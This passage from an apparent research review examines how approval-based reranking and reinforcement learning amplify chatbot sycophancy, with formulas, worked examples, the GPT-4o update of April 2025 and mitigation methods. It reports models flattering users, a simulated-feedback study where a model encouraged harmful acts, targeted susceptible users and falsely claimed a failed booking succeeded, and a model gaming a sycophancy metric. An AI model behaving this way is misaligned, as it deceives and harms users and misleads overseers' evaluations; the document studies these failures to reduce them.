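Even for these requests, developers have to decide which reaction counts, since Chai's users talked longest with one reranker and came back more often to others. A task with no easy check may also still have better and worse answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguous advice alongside open-ended writing, but advice, unlike a bedtime story, can turn out badly for the person who follows it.

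Selecting for approval makes sense when the only purpose of a response is to get a good reaction from the user. The case for it is weaker when the response makes a claim that could be false or when the result affects someone else.

The warm response to the four-line sonnet would have done little harm if the poet had written it for fun and wanted to share it. But the poet asked whether to send it to a magazine, where an editor decides what to accept. Even if poetry has no objective standard, a scorer trained on poets' ratings predicts the taste of poets rather than that of the editor. The poem's length is also a matter of fact rather than taste, since a sonnet has fourteen lines and this poem has four.

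Advice about a quarrel is harder to judge because there is no agreed correct answer. A reasonable person could reject the Reddit verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used as their standard, and a user who quarrels with their sister may know things about her that no outside judge does. The lack of an exact standard does not make approval the right one. Participants rated validating advice higher and were less willing to apologise after reading it, and their ratings did not include the other person's view. A judge can at least check whether a response invented facts, or left out the other person's side when the user had described it.

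Replying to a critic in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues concede that the right amount of agreement depends on the chatbot's role. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* lists adviser, neutral outside opinion, editor and assistant as roles that carry different expectations, and notes that users often see one system in several of them. This is as much a problem for selecting by approval as for any fixed standard of correctness. A person who wants an editor and a person who wants an audience may send the same poem with the same message, and a scorer trained on both will learn an average of what they like.

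Users sometimes prefer to be corrected. Chatbot Arena voters who had invited disagreement slightly preferred the less agreeable response when their claim was invalid. Much of what people like about a response is its manner, and their reaction is a fair guide to that, even in advice and feedback. The tactful and frank comments on the sonnet both mention that it is too short, so a poet's preference for the tactful one is a good reason to choose it. That preference would not be a good reason to choose a comment that failed to mention the missing ten lines.

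## How does reranking compare with training on the same scores?

Best-of-n selection uses an approval scorer to choose among a model's responses and doesn't change the model's weights. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the weights so that the model itself writes higher-scoring responses. Both can make a chatbot more flattering, but training can go much further, and its effects are harder to undo.

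### How selection can supply an aim that the model lacks

Suppose a developer trains a language model only to imitate ordinary text and never rewards it for pleasing anyone. Its comments on the four-line sonnet will still vary, because ordinary text includes both gushing and blunt reviews. If one comment in twenty is gushing, as in the earlier example, and an approval scorer always ranks such a comment first, a best-of-16 system shows the user a gushing comment 56 per cent of the time. The model writes gushing comments no more often than it would without the scorer, so the system's tendency to please comes from the scorer choosing among the model's varied comments.

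The comparison with training can be made exact. Developers usually set up reinforcement learning to maximise a reward R minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(R/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that if the reward is the logarithm of the score quantile U and β is 1/(n − 1), the multiplier becomes Uⁿ⁻¹. This is the weight that best-of-n selection gives each response, apart from the constant n. Someone who saw only the responses could not tell the reranked system from a model trained perfectly on that reward.

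Inspecting the base model's weights would not reveal an aim that lies in the reranker. *Discovering Agents* (2022) discusses a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. If developers built the user model from past click data, a change in how people react would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. A reranker trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings depends on people's reactions in the same way, but the base model's weights do not.

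### What n candidates can and cannot do

Selection can return only responses that the base model generates and, as shown earlier, makes no response more than n times as likely. A response's log-probability therefore rises by at most log n, or 2.8 nats at n = 16. Picking one of sixteen responses is equivalent to making four yes-or-no choices, and the rest of what determines the text comes from the base model.

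This limit matters mainly for rare faults. If the model writes a manipulative reply once in a million attempts, best-of-16 selects it at most sixteen times in a million, and a pool would need about 690,000 candidates to have a 50% chance of containing it. Shapira and colleagues show that the ideal form of reinforcement learning also has almost no effect on agreement when the base model almost always corrects the user, unless the pressure is very strong. But the multiplier exp(R/β) has no fixed ceiling, so strong enough training can turn a rare response into the usual one.

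Many changes in a model's responses are small enough that either reranking or training could produce them. Meta's training on predicted hearts roughly quadrupled the share of responses containing "bye", and choosing among four candidates could in principle have done the same.

### How choices add up over a conversation

The limit of log n applies to one reply, and a chatbot with a reranker makes a new choice at every turn. The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its messages. If users respond in the same way to the same history, their own messages contribute the same factors with and without the reranker. The total divergence is then the sum of the average divergences at each reply, so over T replies

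$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le T\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right)$$

Beirami and colleagues analyse the corresponding case within a single response, where a system writes n versions of a block of text, picks the best and continues from there. *CoDe* (2025) uses the same calculation for image generation.

Choosing each of thirty replies from four candidates allows up to 19 nats of KL divergence from the original model. That is as much as one choice among about 530 million complete conversations, but the system generates only 120 responses. The conversation will be less pleasing than the best of 530 million, because each choice considers only the next reply. Repeated choices are still efficient. According to *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), choosing block by block reaches similar scores with far fewer candidates than choosing once among finished responses.

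The selected replies also affect later candidates, because the model reads the conversation so far and tends to continue in the same manner. Suppose 10 per cent of candidates flatter the user at the start or after a plain reply, and 30 per cent do so after a flattering one. Without selection, the share of flattering replies settles at 12.5 per cent. If a scorer always picks a flattering candidate when a pool of four contains one, the share is 34 per cent in the first reply and settles at about 59 per cent within a few turns. The best-of-n tests of sycophancy described earlier graded single selected responses, so they would not have measured any such build-up, and its size in real conversations is unknown.

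### Changed weights and unchanged ones

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more scorers grade them, and the software adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. It then repeats the process with the adjusted model.

| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model's weights | Unchanged | Changed |
| Cost | n responses for every reply | Costly training, then one response per reply |
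| Largest change to a response's probability | n times | No fixed limit |
| Removal | Switch off or replace the scorer | Restore an older model or retrain |
| Test of the model alone | Misses the effect | Can detect it, with the right prompts |

Reinforcement learning moves a model further from the original than best-of-n does because each training step starts from the result of the last. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n, by contrast, as a search close to the original model. In their experiments, divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when no penalty limited it. With best-of-n, it grew roughly with the logarithm of n, the number of responses sampled.

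A larger divergence does not by itself mean more harm, because much of the change may have nothing to do with the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods by how much the scorer's own score had risen, the methods' losses of true quality looked much more similar. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in score for the same true gain, but its true quality peaked higher.

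When qualities follow a bell curve, selection comes close to the largest gain any method could achieve at the same divergence from the original model. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in this case, no method can raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations at a divergence of K. At n = 16 the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and the best of sixteen draws averages 1.77. The ceiling set by the amount of preference data, described earlier for selection, applies equally to training, so a company with too little data can't escape the scorer's errors by changing method.

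Selection is also easier to revise. When preferences change, a developer has to retrain a model that learned from them, but with best-of-n only the scorer needs an update, as *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes. Because a reranker can be added without retraining the model, its effect is easy to overlook. A company could test a model for sycophancy, publish the result and add a reranker later. In the example above, a test of the model alone would find gushing in 5 per cent of comments, while users of a best-of-16 system would see it in 56 per cent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that "Pro" tiers of chat models often use techniques related to best-of-n, so the product people pay for can differ from the model someone tested.

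Sharma and colleagues provide the closest direct comparison, using the Claude 2 preference model for both reranking and training. Sycophantic feedback rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as it had when the reranker chose from larger pools. Repetition of the user's mistakes also rose during training, whereas larger pools had reduced it. The two tests started from different models, and the training used its own mix of prompts, so the method may not explain the difference. Still, a developer cannot assume that a scorer that reduces a fault in reranking will also reduce it in training.

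### Feeding the picks back into training

Reranking becomes part of training if a developer trains the model on the responses that the scorer picked. The textbook calls this rejection sampling, and it uses the same generate-and-score procedure as best-of-n. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) says that developers most often build preference data in a similar way, by drawing several responses from one model and having a person, a reward model or an LLM judge identify the better and worse ones.

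BOND trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. Sessa and colleagues designed it to save computation and tested it on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models, but did not measure sycophancy. The training can be repeated, and choosing the best of n from a model that already imitates best-of-n is equivalent to choosing the best of n² from the original. With perfect imitation and n = 4, the gushing comments in the example would rise from 5 per cent of the model's output to 19 per cent after one round, 56 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. Each reply would take no more computation than at the start. Switching off the reranker would no longer reduce the gushing, because the model itself would have learned to produce the responses the reranker favours.

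*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes another option, in which the developer keeps best-of-n in the product and trains the model to give good results after selection. Testing that model on its own would be even less informative, since it was never trained to make its unselected responses good.

Users' choices can push models towards higher approval even when there is no scorer and nobody has written down a reward or intends to maximise approval. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each request, and the ones people choose to enlarge have ended up in public training data. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove that when each new model learns only from such picks, the average reward rises towards the highest level the first model could reach,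 while the variation in reward disappears. With very many options per choice, t rounds have the same effect as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t.

Mixing in original data at every round limits the drift but does not prevent it. If half of each training set came from the original model and half from best-of-4 picks, the gushing share in the example would level off at about 49 per cent. The proofs assume models that learn their training data perfectly, and Ferbach and colleagues experimented on small images and artificial data, so neither shows how fast a chatbot would drift.

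### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user approval entered training directly. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

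The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the existing training rewards. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of the other changes had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

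Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user results. Those results included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training, so they could not expose a bias that users share.

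OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The account is therefore good evidence that a company's usual checks can miss a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs reward contributed to the sycophancy. A reranker trained on the same thumbs ratings could have passed the same A/B test, but removing it would have been simpler and would have left the rest of the update in place.

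### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of user feedback in a simulation. They started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which already had safety training. Language models played the users and rated conversations from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained on both groups, then collected new conversations.

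Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because simulated users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it.

When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to treat the others appropriately. The profiles described these users as gullible or dependent, but the cue could be arbitrary. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the model learned to target those whose favourite colour was red when that was the only difference in their profiles. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, so testing a trained model can also miss the problem if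 the prompts don't resemble those that trigger it.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained only on the top conversations and got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. A simple calculation shows how selection and retraining could reach behaviour that is very rare at first. If one conversation in a thousand contains it and all of those land in the top sixteenth, perfect imitation raises the share to 1.6 per cent after one round and 26 per cent after two, and after three it fills the training set. A reranker with n = 16 and fixed weights would stay at 1.6 per cent for each reply. (The researchers selected across different conversations, so their procedure was not best-of-16 for each prompt.)

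The simulation shows what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how often that happens. The researchers had no real users and picked situations in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that some of these were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. A reranker could also treat users differently, because its scorer takes the conversation as input, but only if the base model already wrote the harmful replies often enough for them to appear among the candidates.

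### How much sycophancy exists before preference training

The stage-by-stage tests by Yang and colleagues weigh against the idea, which the cases above could suggest, that sycophancy comes from approval training. The table shows the change in percentage points on their three benchmarks during preference training, starting from the instruction-tuned model, which had learned from example conversations.

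| Benchmark | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a right answer when the user objects | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validating or not challenging people who seek advice | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after instruction tuning, when the models scored between 75 and 84 per cent on the advice benchmark. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on opinion questions, came when OLMo 3 was trained on rewards for checkable answers, which did not measure approval.

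These results do not rule out human preferences as a source of sycophancy. The preferred responses in the training data still scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. But instruction tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, so the models had more opportunity to learn sycophancy from it. Other models had written a sizeable part of the instruction-tuning examples, and Yang and colleagues point out that those models had been through preference training themselves. Some of the sycophancy may therefore come from that earlier selection for approval. The models studied were also small, with three to eight billion parameters, and the study did not test training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or return visits.

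This finding makes the limits described above much less reassuring for reranking. A model can please users in most of its responses even without having been rewarded for it, so an approval scorer can have several sycophantic candidates to choose from even at n = 4. The scorer can add little, though, when nearly every candidate is already sycophantic. If 80 per cent of candidates validate the user on a given prompt, a scorer that always prefers validation can raise the rate by at most 20 percentage points.

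## Which changes to the scorer or the selection rule reduce the bias?

Developers can change the scorer or the rule that picks a response from its scores. Most published changes address scorer error by making selection rely less on scores that are likely to be wrong. Tests of the new selection rules measured mathematical accuracy or general quality. These rules can fail to reduce flattery if users like it and the scorer correctly predicts their approval. Reducing a bias that users and the scorer share requires information that approval does not contain, such as which claims are false.

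### Selecting less strongly

The simplest change is to stop always returning the top-scoring response. In soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues study as a defence against overoptimisation, the system draws one response from the pool at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\kappa\, r(x,y_j)}}$$

The number κ sets the selection strength. At zero, every candidate has the same chance, and as κ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four comments on the sonnet, with their approval scores of −0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.9, the chances are:

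| Selection rule | Frank | Tactful | Warm | Gushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| κ = 1 | 5% | 17% | 31% | 47% |
| κ = 3 | 0.1% | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| Ordinary best-of-n | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At κ = 1, the gushing response appears about one and a half times as often as the warm one, the same ratio in which raters would choose them under the Bradley–Terry formula. The system then reproduces the raters' modest preference instead of always selecting the response that most of them prefer. But no positive κ makes the tactful response more likely than the gushing one.

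Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which returns the top-scoring candidate from a pool whose size varies. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and generates that many candidates plus one, so the average pool has μ + 1 candidates. The advantage is mainly mathematical, in that the method stays within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible divergence from the base model for a given average score quantile. Ideal reinforcement learning reaches that minimum, so a developer could use Best-of-Poisson to preview a trained model without training it.

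Both methods still need a setting, and HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, finds one. It requires a sample of responses that have both an approval score and a true quality score:

1. Convert each approval score to its quantile.
2. Estimate from the sample how average true quality changes as selection gets slightly stronger.
3. Return the setting at which that change is zero.

In the earlier example with careless, tactful and gushing replies, the chance of a tactful one was 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ. This is highest at n = 2.7, so HedgeTune would set the pool size to three, and about two-thirds of users would get a tactful reply.

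Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on a scorer that disagreed with true quality only on the top 5 per cent of responses. With a well-chosen κ and at least roughly 50 candidates, soft selection gave about 10 per cent more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which also supplied the true quality scores. Where true quality rose and then fell under ordinary selection, soft selection could reach the peak and avoid the decline. Where a scorer disagreed with true quality throughout, the best κ was zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

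HedgeTune's effect on flattery depends on where the quality scores come from. If a developer uses users' own ratings and users share the scorer's bias, average measured quality rises with every extra candidate, and HedgeTune will select the largest pool available. If graders check accuracy instead, it will select a weaker setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the scores from an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model, but either may favour flattery too. Even with perfect grades, weakening selection can at most return the system to the base model's behaviour. On prompts where agreement always scores higher, the best setting is n = 1, and users still get agreement as often as the base model writes it. The method also assumes that quality has a single peak as selection gets stronger, which may not hold for a scorer with several biases.

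### Limiting what a high score can gain

Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that limits how much more likely any response can become. It multiplies each response's original probability by

$$w = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\theta}{\beta}\right)$$

β sets how cautious the selection is, and θ is a threshold that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The system draws a pool to estimate θ, then goes through candidates one at a time. It rejects any that score below θ and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to its weight.

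If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the top response becomes ten times as likely, however many candidates the system draws. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand was worthless but got the scorer's top score. Ordinary selection from a pool of a thousand returns such a response 63 per cent of the time, while this rule does so about 1 per cent of the time. The rule helps much less when the fault is common. If the top-scoring tenth of responses are all gushing, it returns a gushing response 75 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for best-of-16.

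Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on what any selection rule can achieve. It depends on the scorer's average squared error ε² and on a coverage coefficient C, which measures how rare the desired responses are. If an ideal model would write only good responses, and these make up one in twenty of the base model's, C is 20. In the worst case, every rule falls short of the ideal by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

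Their own rule matches this limit up to a constant factor. Even with the best n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be on the order of the cube root of Cε², which is larger than the square root when Cε² is small. With C = 20 and ε² = 0.001, the square root is 0.14 and the cube root is 0.27, ignoring constant factors.

The error ε depends on how quality is defined. A scorer that predicts approval perfectly has no error if quality means approval, and this theory then gives no reason to avoid flattery. If quality means accuracy, the same scorer may have a large error that more data on user reactions will not reduce.

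On mathematics and science questions, the pessimistic rule had a higher average accuracy than best-of-n in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and a budget of 8,192 candidates. The clearest gain was on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) with an OpenAssistant reward model, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent relative to the base model, whereas the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9 per cent. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers tuned β but did not tune n for best-of-n. They attribute the small differences to the yes-or-no grading, because their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to the best possible performance under such grading.

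### Penalising unusual responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of responses that look unusual, on the grounds that reward models make most of their errors there. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the base model's ordinary responses. The predictor does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text, so its error E measures how unusual a response is. The system then selects the response with the highest value of

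$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, E(x,y)$$

The method needs no labels beyond those used for the reward model, and computing E takes about as much compute as computing the score. The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested pools of up to 512 candidates on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. Each cell lists the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

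| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In Yu and colleagues' figures, GSM8K accuracy falls 1.5 points after its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with n. The penalty still prevented most of the decline, but it had to be fairly strong. With scores and errors on the same scale and 512 candidates, a penalty weight of 0.2 gave 72.5 per cent accuracy, and a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0 per cent.

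On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked best. Typical responses followed the required format and gave a direct answer. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

A penalty on unusual responses may not reduce flattery, because flattery is often typical. The small models that Yang and colleagues tested usually took the user's side on opinion questions even before preference training. A predictor trained on such a model's responses would rate agreement as typical and might rate a plain correction as unusual. The penalty could then lower the correction's score and make sycophancy worse. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only reasoning problems.

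### Averaging several scorers

If different scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make a response that only one of them overrates less likely to be selected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of sixteen responses was best more than half the time.

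On a summarisation task, best-of-n selection using the average of five separately pretrained scorers beat the base model 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five scorers from the same pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for a single scorer. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons, so it may have shared some of the scorers' errors, though a language model not trained on that data also preferred the ensembles. The main drawback is having to pretrain several models from scratch.

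*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combines the scores more cautiously, using either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score protects against an overrated response as long as at least one scorer does not overrate it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually did as well or better.

An ensemble of scorers cannot correct an error that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning, the share of responses formatted as lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, although lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Every scorer in the ensemble rewarded lists. Scorers trained on the same thumbs ratings or votes will likewise all give higher scores to responses that agree with the user, so combining them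 will not remove that bias.

Averaging scorers could even strengthen a bias that they share. In an earlier example, the reward gap in favour of agreement was 0.20, other variation in scores had a standard deviation of 1, and 30 per cent of candidates agreed with the user. Best-of-64 selected a response that agreed about 40 per cent of the time. If all that other variation were independent noise in the scorers, averaging five of them would reduce its standard deviation to 0.45 and leave the gap at 0.20. The selected response would then agree about 55 per cent of the time, because the gap would be larger relative to the noise.

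### Correcting a specific error

Developers who know which error they want to correct can change the scorer. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in an opening hedge, and took the average difference in the models' internal activations. They then removed that component before each model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models. The models still scored direct answers higher on questions that they ranked correctly, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The correction is appropriate because much of the penalty on hedging is probably scorer error.

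When the researchers applied the same technique to length in best-of-n selection, with 64 candidates for each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Removing the component for agreement, however, could not reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for right ones or causing other losses. In these scorers, agreement and useful signals of quality appear to lie along the same direction.

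Other methods change how the scorer learns. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the phrase "Yes, you are right" was a less reliable sign of a correct response in the tests than in the training data. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47 per cent in the worst case, about the same as random scoring, while a model trained to ignore the phrase lost less accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar benefit on responses that are flattering but wrong.

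These tests of sycophancy treat agreement as a misleading clue to quality. But if users do prefer agreement, it helps predict their approval, and a scorer trained to ignore it will make less accurate predictions. A company that judges its scorer by that accuracy would conclude that the training had made it worse.

### Subtracting a score for sycophancy

A penalty for sycophancy accepts that loss on purpose. Papadatos and Freedman subtract a sycophancy score S from the reward model's score R:

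$$\hat R = R - \lambda S$$

S comes from a linear probe, a one-layer classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations. The probe was trained on four-fifths of about 400 labelled examples and classified 94 per cent of the rest correctly. Training on opinion questions alone would have taught it to penalise all agreement. The examples therefore also included questions with known answers, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if both the user and the response were wrong.

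To set λ, they generated 32 neutral comments on each of a set of poems and measured how much both scores varied among them. They chose the λ that made the average variation in the penalty three-quarters of the average variation in the reward, so that the reward still counted for more. For the sonnet, suppose the probe gives −1 to the frank and tactful comments, 1 to the warm one and 2 to the gushing one, and λ is 0.5. The adjusted scores are then 0.1 for the frank comment, 1.4 for the tactful one, 1.0 for the warm one and 0.9 for the gushing one. The tactful comment wins. It has the same probe score as the frank one, but raters like it better.

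This is one of the few remedies tested directly on sycophancy in best-of-n selection. The gap between feedback on liked and disliked poems shrank as the pool grew, instead of widening. But part of the training data closely resembled the test, since it included feedback on other poems. Feedback that matched the user's opinion was labelled sycophantic and more neutral feedback was not, whatever the quality of the poem. A probe trained this way may well penalise deserved praise, and a smaller gap would not reveal this. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

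### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues ask how large such a penalty needs to be. They look for the model that stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary preference training but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. Their Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one, and that a developer can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing response:

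$$\lambda^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}\big]}\right\}$$

As in the previous section, β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the base model. The averages cover the base model's agreeing and correcting responses to the prompt, and e^{r/β} is the factor by which training would multiply a response's probability before rescaling. If that factor is larger on average for agreeing responses, the agreement penalty cancels the difference; otherwise, no agreement penalty is needed. For instance, if agreement adds exactly 0.2 to every score, the agreement penalty is 0.2.

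The order of responses within each group does not change, so the scorer can still rank a kind correction above a blunt one. But the guarantee is limited, because if the base model agrees with a false claim 80 per cent of the time, the corrected model will too.

The theorem covers training rather than best-of-n, where the right penalty depends on n. With the shifted scores from the earlier example, a penalty of 0.2 keeps agreement at 30 per cent for any pool size. With the clustered scores, which have the same reward gap, the same penalty lowers agreement to 20 per cent at n = 4, so a smaller one would be enough. At n = 16, selection reduces agreement even without a penalty, so none is needed. A developer would have to tune the penalty for the pool size used in deployment.

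Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of work, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement may still rise on individual prompts. They did not test this penalty but cite the experiment by Papadatos and Freedman as support. That experiment shows that a penalty can work, but it set λ by the three-quarters rule and applied the penalty to every prompt, not only those with a false belief.

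### What a detector of unwarranted agreement has to know

The minimal penalty applies only to prompts with a false belief, so the system has to identify which beliefs are false. Otherwise it would penalise all agreement. If four in five users are right, it would penalise four agreements with true beliefs for every agreement with a false one. A detector that can distinguish true beliefs from false ones is already close to a correctness checker.

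Agreement can also be hard to recognise, because a response may endorse a belief through selective framing, which Shapira and colleagues note is difficult to tell apart from neutrality. Even a detector that looks accurate on random responses can fail almost every time in a large pool, because selection can favour the responses it misses. Suppose that 70 per cent of candidates agree with a false claim, and that the detector catches nine in ten of these, which the system discards. That leaves 7 per cent of all candidates agreeing undetected. If the approval scorer ranks any of them above every correction, the system returns one 25 per cent of the time at n = 4, 69 per cent at n = 16 and 99 per cent at n = 64.

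### Adding truthfulness to the score

Sharma and colleagues reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection by adding a short request for truthful answers before the conversation in the scorer's input. This requires no new labels or training. It probably works because the score then predicts how someone who asked for the truth would receive the response. But the request adds no knowledge, so a scorer that scores a persuasive falsehood as if it were true will still rank it highly. The request may also do little for a small classifier trained on hearts, if such requests were rare in its data.

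A separate accuracy score can add information that the approval score lacks. In the sonnet example, adding the accuracy score to the approval score with a weight above about 0.11 makes the tactful comment win. With a lower weight, the gushing comment's approval outweighs its inaccuracy. Alternatively, the system can discard every response below a minimum accuracy score and choose among the rest by approval, so that high approval cannot make up for low accuracy. The system then needs a fallback for pools where no response passes, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an inaccurate response that the filter misses, as with the detector.

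Either version requires running a second scorer on every candidate, and someone has to decide how much approval to give up. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests this balance can shift by accident.

### Changing who labels

Developers can also try to keep the preference for agreement out of the training data. If people who judge their own prompts favour agreement most, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture, training on independent raters' judgments would produce a less biased scorer. Independent raters cost money, unlike thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and they know less about what the user needed. They may also hold common misconceptions, so difficult subjects call for experts or for raters with time to check the responses.

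Labels from a language model avoid some of these costs. Papadatos and Freedman tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained entirely on synthetic preferences, and found that sycophantic feedback fell as n grew, even without their penalty. They suggest that the model may have escaped direct human bias, or may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. The first explanation is less certain because the language model that produced the preferences was itself prone to sycophancy.

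*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) computes a reward without preference labels or an answer key, by comparing a group of the model's own responses to the same question using a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. On one dataset, sycophancy fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy when the user had made a statement rose from 80 to 93 per cent. This was a test of training, so it does not show how the reward would perform in a reranker. The reward favours the answer that the model's own knowledge best supports, so it would not correct a model's false belief. In two training runs, the model also lowered its sycophancy score by giving identical answers in both test conditions, a failure visible only in the accuracy figures.
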